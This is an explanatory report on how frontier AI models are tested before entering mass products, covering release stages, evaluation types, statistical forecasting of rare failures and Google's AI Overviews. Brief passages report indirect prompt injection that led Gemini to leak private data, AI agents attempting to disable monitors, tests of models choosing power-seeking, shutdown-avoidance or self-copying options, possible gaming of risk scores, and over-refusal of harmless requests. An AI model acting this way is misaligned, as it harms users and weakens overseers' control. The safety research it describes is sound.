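# Testing frontier AI models before they are built into products used by millions

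## How a model gets from the data centre into a product people already use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. Companies such as Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI train these models on large clusters of specialised chips, then build them into search engines, messaging apps, social networks and assistants that already have many users. This is called platform integration. Microsoft also builds frontier models into its office software, but largely uses models that other companies trained. People who use an integrated product have usually not chosen the model behind it. Someone who opens a search page may get a different model from the one that answered the day before, without having installed anything.

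Before such a change, developers run pre-release evaluations, which are tests whose results are available before the model reaches its intended users. They publish part of the results in a safety report, also called a model card or system card. The steps from training to launch follow a fairly regular order, and Google has publicly described much of its own process.

### The release path

In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next fragment in a very large collection of text, code, images, audio and video, while engineers periodically save copies of it, called checkpoints. There is little behaviour to test yet, because the network continues text and does not hold a conversation. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family of that name, the engineers filter the data against the company's strictest content policies and measure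 how readily they can steer the model towards different viewpoints. They can also halt the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. About 4.5% of the computed steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were replays or rollbacks for debugging.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. At Google, the scores come partly from human preferences and partly from a second model that grades answers against a written rubric. Automated tests measure the safety and helpfulness of successive versions, and the development team adjusts the training in response. These two aims conflict. Gemini 2.0 models broke content rules less often than the previous generation but refused many harmless requests, so Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer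 of them and acknowledged that this could affect its automated safety scores.

The development team then chooses a checkpoint to put forward. A test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested, so readers of a safety report need to know which one that was. Reports do not always make this clear. Google states in the text of its report that Gemini 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-17" stayed below its danger levels, but the table of results is labelled "up to version 06-05". Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the later version went through every test.

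Google then tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It runs these tests at regular intervals, and also when it expects or sees an unusual jump in ability, so some of the evidence for a release may come from an earlier checkpoint. It sets an alert threshold well below the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which it requires extra safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google still released the model, and responded by planning more frequent testing and speeding up work on safeguards.

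Safeguards such as trained refusal, filters, account monitoring and restricted access lower the risk without removing the capability. At about this stage, Google has staff from outside the development team run what it calls assurance evaluations on the trained model. They keep their prompts secret from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass, and report back only general findings. Outside experts and a government body also test models with new capabilities or large gains in performance. The assurance results go to the teams that will deploy the model, who can add filters, and to the Responsibility and Safety Council of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google says the council "informs release decisions", which is weaker than a veto, so management presumably makes the final decision.

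The product team now combines the model with its instructions, filters, tools and interface, and tests the combination. Whoever is responsible for the product can hold back the launch at this point, even if the model has passed its own tests.

Employees often use a new model in their own work, which gives the company another chance to observe it. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, an account of an October 2026 earnings call, teams working on Chrome, advertising and Search used the Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. This is a company's claim about productivity and has little bearing on safety. Engineers are also unrepresentative of the public, because they rarely bring a model the medical worries or late-night conversations that people will bring to it in a messaging app.

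The company then begins a staged rollout, releasing the model to successively larger or less trusted groups and deciding between stages whether to continue. Google chose cybersecurity experts as the first users of Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model than Argon. OpenAI staged its "dots", always-on agents that watch a user's email and calendar and act without a prompt, by subscription plan and region. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that Pro subscribers and some business customers had them first. In December OpenAI opened them to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and extended the rollout to Pro and business users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Staging by plan and region limits how many people an early fault can reach, but it does not select users who are good at noticing faults.

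Within a stage, the company may run an A/B test, giving the new version to a random share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest. Because the assignment is random, if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the model is probably the cause. The product team can end the test and return everyone to the old version.

Monitoring continues after launch. Google uses past incidents as starting points for new automated attacks on its models. OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable the monitors, as the journalist Sweta Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A company can withdraw a released model only while it runs on the company's own servers. Google also offers small open models called Gemma that people download and run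 on their own devices, and it cannot recall those copies. Gemma models had passed 900 million downloads by July 2026, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call*, the published remarks of Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026).

### Four kinds of test

Safety reports mix four kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for example, lists automated and human evaluations during and after training, red-teaming by specialists and by programs, ethics and safety reviews before release, and results against the laboratory's capability thresholds.

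Capability tests try to measure the most a model can do, so testers give it favourable conditions. In the cybersecurity tests for Gemini 2.5, the model had between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in one set. Five months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, but it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind judged that it had met the alert threshold but not the capability threshold. Failure on a capability test is often more informative than success. Google reasons that a model that cannot answer its multiple-choice biology questions is less likely to help anyone cause severe harm, whereas a model that can answer them may still lack other things an attacker needs.

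Tests of behaviour and content measure what a model tends to do. Developers give it a set of prompts and count the answers that break policy. In Google DeepMind's automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro did 10.4 percentage points better than its predecessor on text, but slightly worse on prompts in several languages (0.2 points) and on images (3.1 points). Staff who read the flagged answers concluded that nearly all the losses were false alarms or not serious. These figures only compare Gemini 3 Pro with an older model, so they don't show how often its answers break policy.

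In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published research criticising tests that rely on refusal rates and single prompts. Kumari explains that a model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but would fail a person in distress who needed sympathy and directions to human help. A model may also refuse a request at first, then grant it after several follow-up questions. Anthropic's remedy is to have another model play the user and continue the conversation. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

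Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Google DeepMind uses human red-teamers from outside the model development team, along with models that refine their attacks according to a score. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Automated attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce dangerous content in 24.3% of cases, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages are useful for comparing the two models under the same attack, but the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong could be far smaller.

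Only trials with real users, including A/B tests and the early stages of a rollout, show what happens when people use the model. The questions in these trials are the ones people actually ask, in their real proportions. But the evidence comes only after the model has been released to the people in the trial. It also depends on what the company measures. Longer sessions and higher ratings do not establish that the answers were true or safe. The Gemini 3 Pro model card reports no trial of this kind.

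### Chips, versions and cost

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips each, across more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Larger installations are now available, and Pichai described a network that lets customers join a million chips across several sites into one system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital expenditure of about $51.4 billion, including AI infrastructure, between July and September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

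Even at this level of spending, chips are scarce. Pichai called Google "supply constrained" in July, and Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that customer demand still exceeded supply. Companies need the same chips to train models, test them and serve them to users. Testing takes significant computing power. Google's automated red-teaming uses one model to attack, a second to respond and others to judge, and can produce thousands of useful examples an hour. While chips run these tests, they are not available to serve customers. This doesn't prove that any company has skipped a test for lack of chips, but the shortage creates pressure to do so.

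Frequent retraining adds to the testing work because it produces more versions than anyone can test in full. In a single week of July 2026, Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a cybersecurity model, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing and pre-training for Gemini 4 had begun. Google explained that it ran its full set of capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because that model had improved markedly in all areas, which suggests that it would have run fewer tests after a smaller improvement. This policy relies on progress being gradual enough that a model below the alert threshold today is unlikely to have a successor that crosses the capability threshold before the next round of tests. Its safety depends on how wide the gap between the two thresholds is relative to the speed of improvement. The number of hard cybersecurity challenges solved rose from 6 to 11 in five months,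 which is a reason to want a wide gap.

A company pays to train a model once but pays to serve it with every answer, so serving cost affects which model it puts in a product. Google makes its smaller Flash models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a large one, giving good quality at a lower serving cost. Pichai called the Flash series the company's "workhorse". According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, by late 2024 Google had cut the cost per query of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, by 90% in 18 months while doubling the size of the model. At the scale of a search engine, the cheaper model is often the one that most people get, so it needs its own tests.

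Google's figures on indirect prompt injection show that one model's test results can be a poor predictor of another's. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Google measured how often an attack got a model to send private information to an outsider, across 500 simulated cases. One automated method succeeded in 63.8% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 4.2% against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another method succeeded more often against Flash (53.6%) than against Pro (30.8%).

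### The model and the product

A product adds instructions, filters, tools, access to data and an interface to the model, which is the trained network, and any of these can change what the network does. A model on its own cannot read a mailbox or send a message, so Google had to give Gemini tools for both to test the email attack.

The features a product adds to a model can raise or lower its risk. OpenAI's dots can sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords and make purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment. Testing the model alone would miss both the risk created by these abilities and the safeguard. Smaller design choices also matter. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke content rules slightly more often when the display included the model's intermediate reasoning.

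The model in a given product may also differ from the one in the published report, because Google states that its products use "Gemini (or a custom version of Gemini)". The Gemini 3 Pro card covers a model that Google distributes through six channels, from a programming interface for developers to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Google DeepMind lists possible deterioration over long conversations among the model's main risks. This will matter less to someone who types one question into a search page than to someone who talks to an assistant for an hour, but measuring the difference would require testing each product separately.

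The number of users also depends on the product, and companies count users in different ways. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users across its family of apps in September, counting everyone who opened one of them, whether or not they used AI. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that about 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, by October. The 3.64 billion figure is closer to the audience Meta could reach by switching an AI feature on by default. *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a total of one billion users for the Gemini app without a time period, while Google's July figure of 950 million was monthly. Mint gives a growth rate for Microsoft's Copilot assistant but no total.

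| Product | Users | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp | 3.64 billion a day, with or without AI | September 2026 | Meta |
| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | Mediasat |
| AI Mode in Google Search | More than 1 billion a month | July 2026 | Pichai |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | October 2026 | Associated Press |
| Muse agent (US and Canada) | More than 10 million accounts | October 2026 | Veiga |
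| Microsoft Copilot | Daily users up more than fivefold in a year | October 2026 | Mint |

At this scale, even very rare faults occur regularly. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users asked one question a week, a fault found in one in a million answers would occur about 1,200 times a week. A test of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it.

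## Forecasting failures that appear only among millions of queries

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 representative conversations through a model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand. That is weak assurance for a product that handles 100 million conversations a day, which at that rate would fail 100,000 times a day.

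Rare faults can also escape much larger tests. A fault that affects one in 10 million queries would occur about ten times a day in the same product, but a million test queries would have only a 9.5% chance of revealing it. The developer would need about 30 million test queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Both calculations assume that the test conversations have the same mix as real ones, and both depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds every other case in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. Each wider definition can only raise the total, so a published figure, such as the violation rate Google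 has stated for AI answers in Search, is hard to interpret without its definition.

### A probability for every query

Running tens of millions of tests before every release is rarely practical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed getting more information from each test instead. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's models.

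A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a query one time and give a harmful answer to the same query the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that asking it once produces a specified unwanted output. If a model has refused two queries every time anyone tried them, both get the same result on a pass-or-fail test, even though one may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the other one in a billion.

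For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest of the probabilities, max(p₁, …, pₙ). In a misuse test it is roughly the strength of the best attack among n attempts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ, or P(p > τ). It counts the queries that cause the failure routinely.
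- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries, each asked once, causes the failure: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk would be 0.001% and the behaviour frequency would be zero for any threshold above 0.001%, but the aggregate risk would be 63%.

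### Extending a line beyond the test set

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure, and a small test set is unlikely to contain them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probabilities in a test set often follow a regular pattern, which they extend to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set.

They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with the probability. It is about −2.6 for a chance of one in a million and 0.37 for a chance of one half. They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line:

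log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples approach one of three distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship is a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training. This analogy doesn't prove that the relationship is a line, so the case for it rests on their experiments.

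They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the risk among n queries, they need the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. By definition, the share above Q(n) is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has a minus sign in front of b, which looks like a slip because it does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, solve the same equation with a plus sign.

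In an example test set of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These mark the start of the top 1% and the top 0.1%. For simplicity, the line below passes through these two points rather than being fitted to the ten highest.

| Share of queries | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
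| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | −1.81 | about 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | −1.41 | about 1.7% (forecast) |

The score rises by 0.41 for queries that are ten times rarer, which is the same as dividing −log p by 1.5. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore have about a 1.7% chance of causing the failure, more than 160 times the highest chance for any query in the test set. With the minus sign as printed, the same numbers would give a forecast of 99.6%.

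### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries on each subject. Jones and colleagues put the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, before post-training. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual results among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and gives no extra weight to the highest.

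Sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most of the tests the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. This calculation takes a single pass through the network, but it captures only part of the risk, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words.

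The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

The average error is less impressive, at 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these misses may have had little practical importance, because the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. For example, a forecast of one in a billion for a true value of one in a million is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but both numbers are tiny. Increasing the test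 set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with only 0.08 for the log-normal method.

The line had a greater advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency, with an average error of 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method. The researchers also used a test set of 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. The average errors for those forecasts were 1.3 powers of ten for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal method.

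A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether any contained useful instructions, again using key words. The forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of the cases where no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later query did, the forecast gave warning. However, these deployments contained at most 10,000 queries, so the forecasts did not have to extrapolate as far.

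Jones and colleagues also tested the method for cases where users have no harmful intent. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives an assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Some options involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's data elsewhere. The method's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no prompt in the test set had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 respectively. The researchers caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

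### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer can get close to this by testing on past usage or running a small trial, but people find new uses for a product, and attackers change their approach when one attempt fails. The experiments did not include attackers who adapt in this way. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so a different sample of test queries can give a noticeably different forecast. The largest deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive.

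Schwarzer and Niekum identified the sources of the forecast errors. Some errors are noise, caused by chance in the test sample. When the line is fitted to ten scores, this noise tends to push the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Other errors arise because the true tail bends away from the line, in either direction. The most serious errors occur when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks.

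In one constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The line extrapolated from the test results therefore reflected only the milder prompts, and its forecast was too low. If common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can fix this.

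The same thing happened with prompts that real people had written. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and a chatbot, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose for its large error. This is a reason not to rely on the 34% figure, because Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries on a subject from the same instructions, and the public's questions are probably more varied.

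To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models are likely to be. They acknowledge that a model trained to lower a risk score may lower it without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for that behavior and did not find it.

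*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an individual query produces a harmful answer. The method samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common enough to count, and weights each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. It also judges the whole answer, whereas Jones and colleagues relied on a single harmful sentence, but it requires access to the model's internal weights, which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have.

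Jones and colleagues found that one small model answered 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them within 10,000 attempts. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so testing one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

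*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behavior from the model's answers alone. The method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, makes variations on them and repeats the selection. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated how often models produced extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. Deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real past conversations, uses a realistic mix of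 queries but cannot measure the rarest failures precisely.

### How scale raises risk

A larger audience raises risk in several ways, and the forecasts above deal with only some of them.

Small harms add up because the expected number of failures doubles when usage doubles. A slightly misleading answer may do little damage to any one person, but the total can be large if 100,000 people receive one every day. Ordinary tests measure this kind of failure fairly well because it is common enough to appear in them.

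With a severe failure, such as help with a weapon that could kill many people, the concern is whether it happens even once. Suppose the chance is one in a billion per conversation. At 100 million conversations a day, the chance of at least one case is 9.5% on any given day and 95% within a month. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would have a 3% chance in the same month. Aggregate risk measures this chance of at least one case, provided that the estimate of the tail is sound.

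More users also means more people trying to misuse the system, and they can try repeatedly. If one attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so an attack that works once in a thousand times has a 63% chance of working within a thousand attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied how to predict such success rates from a small number of attempts. They found that the usual approach, fitting a straight line to the early results on logarithmic scales, predicts poorly, partly because the data points come from the same samples and are not independent, and partly because the trend over the first few attempts may not last. They predicted better by modelling how the chance of success varies between prompts. Their method still assumes that each prompt's chance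 of success is the same on every attempt, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from each refusal.

When everyone uses the same model, one flaw can affect them all at once. Researchers call a related problem algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that, even without such a shock, employers who adopt the same screening algorithm can make worse decisions overall than they did when each used its own, less accurate method. Employers who judge independently make different mistakes, so if one rejects a good applicant, the next may accept them. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants independently, all three will reject only one good applicant in a thousand, compared with one in ten if they share an algorithm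 with the same error rate.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extended the question to foundation models, on which many products are built. It reports that systems trained on shared data appeared more likely to fail the same individuals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere, and argues that the comparison with agriculture is not enough to show that monoculture is bad. A single algorithm may make it harder for people to work towards a better outcome, but it may also make the system too easy to game. Models may be able to vary without losing quality, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which equally accurate models gave conflicting predictions about the same person.

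This research is mainly about selecting people for jobs or loans, but its point about shared errors also applies to an assistant that answers questions. Suppose a million people ask the same health question. If they consult a thousand equally popular sources, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that has a 1% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that all million are. Both cases average 10,000 wrong answers, so an average failure rate does not distinguish them.

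Finally, some human crises are common enough that very many users of a popular product will be in one, whatever the model does. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same person can fall into more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares into about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million users. If the first share stayed the same, it would amount to about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users ChatGPT had by December 2026.

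These estimates describe the people using ChatGPT, but do not show that it caused their distress or answered them badly. They are also uncertain, because detecting rare conversations produces many false positives. A detector that was right 99% of the time, both for people with signs of suicidal planning and for people without them, would still wrongly flag almost seven people for every one it flagged correctly. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

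OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, so a random sample of 3,000 messages would include only one or two. The company therefore tests its models on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than 9%, because OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly. But even a 1% failure rate among the 1.2 million people who have conversations about suicide each week would mean that about 12,000 receive a poor response at a time when it could matter a great deal.

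### Whether scale also speeds up repair

A large audience also helps a company to find and fix faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. In a service with 100,000, the first case would take 100 days on average to appear. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can then correct the fault for everyone with one update.

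OpenAI's work on how its models respond to users in distress is some evidence for this. The company used data from real conversations to define the problem, retrained the model with advice from more than 170 clinicians and measured the results in current traffic. It estimated that, compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5, responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It published these figures a little over ten weeks after that version came out. They are OpenAI's own estimates and use its own definitions, but a small service would have had far fewer conversations to base them on.

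Jones and colleagues also suggest using their method for monitoring. A company could track the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecast how much longer it could run the product at low risk. Because the forecast would use current conversations, it would depend less on the assumption that past queries resemble future ones.

But a service that detects a fault in fewer days may still need to see just as many cases first. Suppose a company needs 20 cases to recognise a fault and then a week to fix it. With 100 million conversations a day and a fault rate of one in 10 million, it sees 20 cases in two days, and another 70 occur during the repair. With one million conversations a day, it takes 200 days to see 20 cases but can expect fewer than one more during the repair. The larger service fixes the fault much sooner but harms about four times as many people. Its faster detection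 helps most when the fault is mild and the repair is quick.

The calculation also assumes that the company can recognise a failure. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time in the conversations they reviewed.

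## AI answers in Google Search, 2024 to 2026

Google ran into several of these problems in May 2024, when it began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the US. An overview is a short answer, written by a version of Gemini, that appears above the ordinary search results and links to web pages. Users did not have to install or turn on the feature. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of one overview that gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks to eat, and another that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

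### The launch and the repairs

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published an explanation on 30 May, as SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) reported. According to her post, *AI Overviews*, Google's ranking systems find relevant pages and a customised language model writes an answer from them. The model is supposed to show only information that the top results support. Google therefore argued that overviews generally don't make things up the way chatbots do, and that most errors come from misreading the query, misreading a page or having few good pages to draw on.

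Before the launch, Google had used red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a share of live search traffic. None of these tests covered the question about rocks because practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread. There was also little serious writing on the subject. Google's systems found a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and the overview repeated it. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

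Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they were not helping. It also tightened the rules for showing them on health topics. The changes it listed all affect which pages the model reads or whether an overview appears, and none involves retraining the model.

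Google can greatly change people's exposure to AI Overviews by changing how many searches trigger them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) reports that BrightEdge, a search-marketing company, found overviews on fewer than 15% of queries in June 2024, compared with 84% during an earlier trial version. Because the earlier figure comes from the trial, the comparison does not show how much of the fall was due to the repairs.

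### One violation in 7 million queries

Google also reported finding a content-policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Google counts an overview as a violation if it contains potentially harmful or obscene information or otherwise breaks its policies. The figure covers much less than an error rate would, because it excludes false statements that break no policy, such as the wrong year for a battle.

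The word "unique" matters too, because a query counts once however many people type it. Suppose people search for 7 million different queries, one of them 10,000 times and the rest twice each. If only the most popular query produces a harmful overview, the rate is one in 7 million unique queries, but about one in every 1,400 overviews shown is harmful. The rate per unique query could also be higher than the rate per overview shown, if most violations occur on unusual queries that one person types once.

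Google says that it monitors feedback and outside reports but does not otherwise explain how it looked for violations, so a harmful answer that nobody noticed would not be counted.

Google said its tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages it extracts from web pages and displays prominently in the results. It gave no accuracy rate for snippets, so readers cannot work out an error rate for overviews. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and assessed the answers by hand. When an overview and a snippet appeared on the same page, they gave inconsistent information in 33% of cases. The inconsistency doesn't show which of them was wrong, but it makes snippets a doubtful standard. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets included any medical safeguard wording.

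### Outside tests of accuracy

The most widely reported accuracy figures come from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. At the request of The New York Times, it tested Google Search in October 2025 and February 2026 with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each AI overview gave the right answer, and its own model to check whether the linked pages supported each claim. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of answers were correct in October, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

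A Google spokesman said the study had "serious holes". The company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for, and said it preferred its own smaller, fact-checked version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. But three points would be a third of a 9% error rate, so this only partly answers the objection. Google's point about realism is also fair, since everyday questions are probably easier than SimpleQA's. On the other hand, Oumi marked an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if something else in it was false.

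In the February test, 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they linked to. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that mismatches between overviews and their sources rose from 37% to 56% after the switch to Gemini 3. The new model gave more correct answers, but users had a harder time confirming them, which a company measuring only accuracy would have missed.

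Sims also reports that in an internal Google test, Gemini 3 gave false information 28% of the time without access to Search. Google's test may have used different questions, but the gap between 28% and 9% suggests that retrieving pages prevents many errors. Retrieval also creates new errors, and tests before release can't cover those that come from pages written later. For example, a BBC journalist published false information on a blog, and Google was repeating it the next day.

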